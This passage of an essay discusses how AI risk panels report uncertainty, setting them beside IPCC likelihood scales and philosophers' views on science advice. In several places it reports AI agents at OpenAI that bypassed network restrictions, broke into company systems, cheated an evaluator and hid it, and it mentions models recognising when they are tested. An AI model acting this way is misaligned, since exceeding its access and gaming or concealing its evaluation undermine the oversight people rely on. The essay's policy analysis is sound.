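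"May" and "no guarantees" are compatible with almost any credence. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) reports Bengio's comment that science cannot currently guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm. Someone could say this whether they put the chance of such harm at 0.01% or 90%. The other chair, the journalist Maria Ressa, went further and called the risks "too high", which is a verdict. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, also gave a verdict when he told governments at the launch "do not wait" (UN News, 2026). On Jeffrey's view a politician is entitled to draw such a conclusion, but Guterres must have used a rough probability of his own, because the panel had not supplied one.

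In September the panel published *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, a brief about an incident at OpenAI. Between May and July 2026, AI agents in the company's cybersecurity training and tests bypassed network restrictions, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On the brief's web page, the panel states that it does not estimate the probability or timing of a severe loss of control. It reviews methods from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as options, without recommending any.

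The panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), uses stronger language. It repeats that the panel does not predict a severe loss of control, and adds that the panel does not treat this uncertainty as evidence that AI will stay controllable. This suspends judgment, much as Levi would recommend. But the release also describes the traditional model of safeguarding as "unravelling", and quotes a panel member, Qinghua Lu, saying that we need to adapt existing safeguards and develop new ones. *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026), a UN News article from the same day carried by Global Issues, presents the panel's options as a call for action.

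Lu's conclusion is easy to accept if the safeguards are cheap, since even a very small chance of disaster would justify them. If they are expensive, the conclusion is much harder to assess. A minister who read only the headline would think that scientists had already weighed the chance of disaster against the cost of the safeguards.

The two bodies also define loss of control differently. According to the UN brief, people have lost control of an autonomous AI system once they can no longer *reliably* steer, limit or halt it. Part of the summer's incident might meet that definition, but it would not meet the one in the International AI Safety Report, because OpenAI regained control without extreme cost. A government that compared statements from the two bodies could easily mistake a difference in definitions for a change in the risk.

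### Likelihood and confidence in climate reports

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gives governments more information about uncertainty. *Climate Change Assessments* (Bradley, Helgeson and Hill, 2017) explains that IPCC writers describe uncertainty on two scales. The likelihood scale has ten phrases, each with an official range of probabilities. The confidence scale runs from "very low" to "very high" and describes how much evidence supports a finding and how well the sources agree. If a likelihood appears with no confidence term, readers should assume that confidence is high or very high.

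The IPCC's 2013 report includes findings on equilibrium climate sensitivity, which is how much the world would eventually warm if the carbon dioxide in the air doubled.

| Climate sensitivity | Likelihood term | Official meaning | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between 1.5°C and 4.5°C | Likely | 66–100% | High |
| Below 1°C | Extremely unlikely | 0–5% | High |
| Above 6°C | Very unlikely | 0–10% | Medium |

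The two scales measure different things. If you know nothing about a coin, you might give it a 50% chance of landing heads. You would give the same estimate, with far more confidence, for a coin that had landed heads in about half of 1,000 tosses. Confidence also depends on how much experts agree. If half of a group of coin experts are sure that a coin will land heads and the other half are sure that it won't, their average is 50%, but it deserves much less confidence than a 50% on which they all agree. Estimates of AI catastrophe are more like the estimate for the first coin, because they rest on little evidence, and there is also some disagreement among experts.

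Neither scale fits the standard decision formula, which requires a single probability. Bradley and colleagues discuss rules that can use a range, such as choosing the option whose worst expected result within the range is least bad. Suppose scientists have medium confidence that the chance of losing control of AI is between 1% and 5%, and high confidence only that it is between 0% and 20%. Suppose also that a government thinks a missed danger (M) would be nine times as bad as a false alarm (F), so if F is 1, M is 9.

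| Range the government uses | Worst expected cost of dismissing the danger | Worst expected cost of treating it as real | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5% (medium confidence) | 0.45 | 0.99 | Dismiss |
| 0–20% (high confidence) | 1.80 | 1.00 | Treat as real |

The government therefore has to decide how much confidence to demand. In Brian Hill's models, which Bradley and colleagues find the most promising, it should demand more when more is at stake. Rudner made a very similar point about accepting hypotheses, but here the government makes the judgment and the scientists only supply the ranges. Bradley and colleagues also think the values of the outcomes should come from society or the policy maker, not from scientific reports. This arrangement seems about as close to Jeffrey's division of labour as any large public body has come.

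### Whose probabilities they are

In *Interpreting the Probabilistic Language in IPCC Reports*, Dethier (2023) argues against reading "likely" in an IPCC report as the shared credence of the scientists who wrote it. For example, the IPCC's writers found that greenhouse gases were "likely" to have caused between 0.5°C and 1.3°C of warming from 1951 to 2010, a range they took from the 90% confidence intervals in two studies. The 90% describes how often the method captures the true value in the long run, not how strongly anyone should believe that the value lies in this particular interval.

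The difference can be large. In studies of what has caused warming, the IPCC has used "very likely" to mean that a statistical test rejected the opposite hypothesis at the 10% level. Suppose researchers in some other field test 1,000 hypotheses, of which 100 are true. Their tests detect 80 of the true ones and wrongly support 90 of the 900 false ones. A hypothesis that passes then has only a 47% chance of being true. (Climate scientists have much more evidence to go on than one test, so the gap there should be far smaller.)

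The figures for climate sensitivity came from Bayesian studies, which do produce probabilities that the value lies in a given range. Even these studies use priors that other researchers chose, often by surveying experts or looking for a mathematically neutral starting point. Dethier concludes that an IPCC likelihood is only a score for how well a hypothesis fits the evidence according to the best available method. This lets the IPCC compare studies that use different statistics, but makes it harder to work out what the numbers mean for a decision.

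The IPCC doesn't quite give governments the credences that Jeffrey asked for. Nobody has a statistical method that could produce even the kind of score the IPCC gives for loss of control of AI. A panel could publish its members' average credence, but the number would need a different label, because it would describe the members as much as AI.

### Hedging a claim until it is safe

A panel with no probability to report may still be able to avoid weighing the costs of error. The philosopher Gregor Betz has argued that scientists can always weaken a claim until the evidence establishes it beyond reasonable doubt. They can say that an outcome is possible, give a range without probabilities, or put a doubtful assumption into an "if" clause. Critics of value-free science assume that scientists must accept or reject plain hypotheses to be of any use to policy makers, but Betz replies that they can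 accept hedged ones instead. Some doubt will always remain, but Betz compares it to doubting that the external world exists, where nobody needs to consider the cost of being wrong before giving advice.

Betz's main example is the IPCC. On his reading of its guidance, writers who can't agree on a probability should make a weaker kind of statement, such as a range of possible values. By that standard, the International AI Safety Report was right to leave out a probability of losing control of AI.

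The sentence "experts disagree about whether loss of control is likely" is true beyond reasonable doubt, and a scientist can assert it without any view about how bad such a loss would be. But a government can learn very little from it. With "likely" in its IPCC sense of at least 66%, the sentence would be true if half the experts said 60% and half said 70%. It would also be true if one expert in a hundred said 90% and the rest said one in a million.

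Suppose the government would require companies to report incidents if the chance of losing control were above 0.1%, license large training runs if it were above 5%, and halt them if it were above 40%. The sentence doesn't settle any of these decisions. A more informative statement might be just as well established. For example, the AI specialists in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gave a median estimate of 3% for extinction from AI by 2100, and the middle half of their estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%. If the government had similar figures for loss of control and trusted them, those figures would support the reporting rule, count against the halt, and leave only the licensing decision open.

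This weakens the usual complaint that hedged advice is useless, but it also exposes a difficulty for Betz. A panel can choose among many true statements with different effects. "Experts disagree" may encourage delay, while "half of the specialists put the risk of extinction at 3% or more" may encourage regulation. Both are true, so a panel can't use the beyond-reasonable-doubt standard to choose between them. It could avoid weighing the effects each time by following a fixed rule, such as always publishing the most precise statement that meets the standard. But some statements are precise about one thing and vague about another, so which is most precise may be unclear.

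Critics also reply that working out how uncertain a finding is can involve the same risks as the finding itself. *Making Uncertainties Explicit*, a chapter on the limits of Jeffrey's ideal, concludes that scientists can achieve it provided that their choices of method add little further uncertainty and nobody is likely to misunderstand or manipulate what they say. It argues that climate science does not meet these conditions. The study of AI catastrophe seems further from meeting both, since changing the list of survival stories can move an estimate by a factor of 27, and AI companies have a great deal of money at stake.

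The International AI Safety Report shows how hard it is to hedge consistently. Bengio and colleagues state without qualification that current systems lack the capabilities to cause a loss of control, but in the same summary they warn that models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected. If so, the first claim is not beyond reasonable doubt. Betz's rule would have required something like "tests have not found these capabilities, but tests can miss them". Five months later, agents at OpenAI broke into another company's systems. The original claim may still have been true, because people stopped the agents, but a government relying on it would have been less prepared than one that had read the hedged version.

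The flat version is shorter and would have prevented some needless alarm. Whoever chose it had to judge, perhaps without noticing, that the remaining doubt was too small to mention. Steele's advisers faced the same problem when they had to round their credences to "low" or "moderate".

### Who draws up the options

According to the speakers at the Australasian Association of Philosophy's conference in July 2026, Jeffrey's division of labour would fail even if a panel solved all these problems and gave governments an accurate probability. His physician faces a decision that someone has already set up, but scientists help governments choose which options, possible states of the world and outcomes to consider. They may even have to help put numbers on how good or bad those outcomes are.

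These choices can change a decision without changing any probability. Suppose scientists put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5% and the government rates the harm at 100.

| Option | Cost of the measure | Remaining chance of catastrophe | Expected total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 5% | 5 |
| Halt development | 10 | 0% | 10 |
| Make companies liable for harm | 1 | 2.5% | 3.5 |

The government will do nothing if the scientists' report covers only the first two options, but it should choose liability if the report covers that too. The scientists' choice of what to include therefore determines the policy, even though the government uses its own values and the 5% is the same in both cases.

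In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) ask why the UN panel chose the OpenAI incident for its first brief and treated it mainly as a failure of alignment. They see it as a failure of corporate oversight, and think the panel has sidelined the established remedy of holding companies liable. The criticism is a little unfair, since the panel's press release calls the neglect of basic cybersecurity the "immediate lesson". But the release then describes the agents' goals as the more serious concern, and a reader who accepts that ranking will probably look for technical solutions first.

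Even a definition can have this effect. The panel's July report broadly describes AI systems as machine systems that perceive, learn and act. In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) objects that this description leaves out the people who build and train the systems, which makes it easier for policy makers to overlook those people's responsibility. The panel's finding that design and deployment decisions are the main drivers of harm supports this objection. The International AI Safety Report has a still narrower scope. Its chapter on loss of control covers AI systems that actively undermine human control but leaves out gradual loss of control, in which people hand over so many decisions that they can no longer take them back. This makes the chapter less useful to a government that mainly fears gradual loss of control.

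A Jeffreyan can reply that none of this affects the credence. Someone who leaves liability out of a report has not changed any probability, and need not have thought about the costs of error. That seems right, so the conference argument doesn't support Rudner's claim about accepting hypotheses. It does show that Jeffrey's proposal requires governments to help frame the question, as well as honest probabilities.

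Governments already have some influence over what scientific panels assess. The countries at Bletchley Park asked for a report on AI's risks, and its writers concentrated on the most capable systems, which the countries' declaration had emphasised. A government can also ask a panel to assess an option the panel left out. But too much involvement would threaten the panel's independence. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* describes the balance as fragile, because governments need assessments that fit political realities and scientists need freedom from political influence. Governments also have to know enough to notice what an assessment leaves out, and the UN panel reports that most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models.
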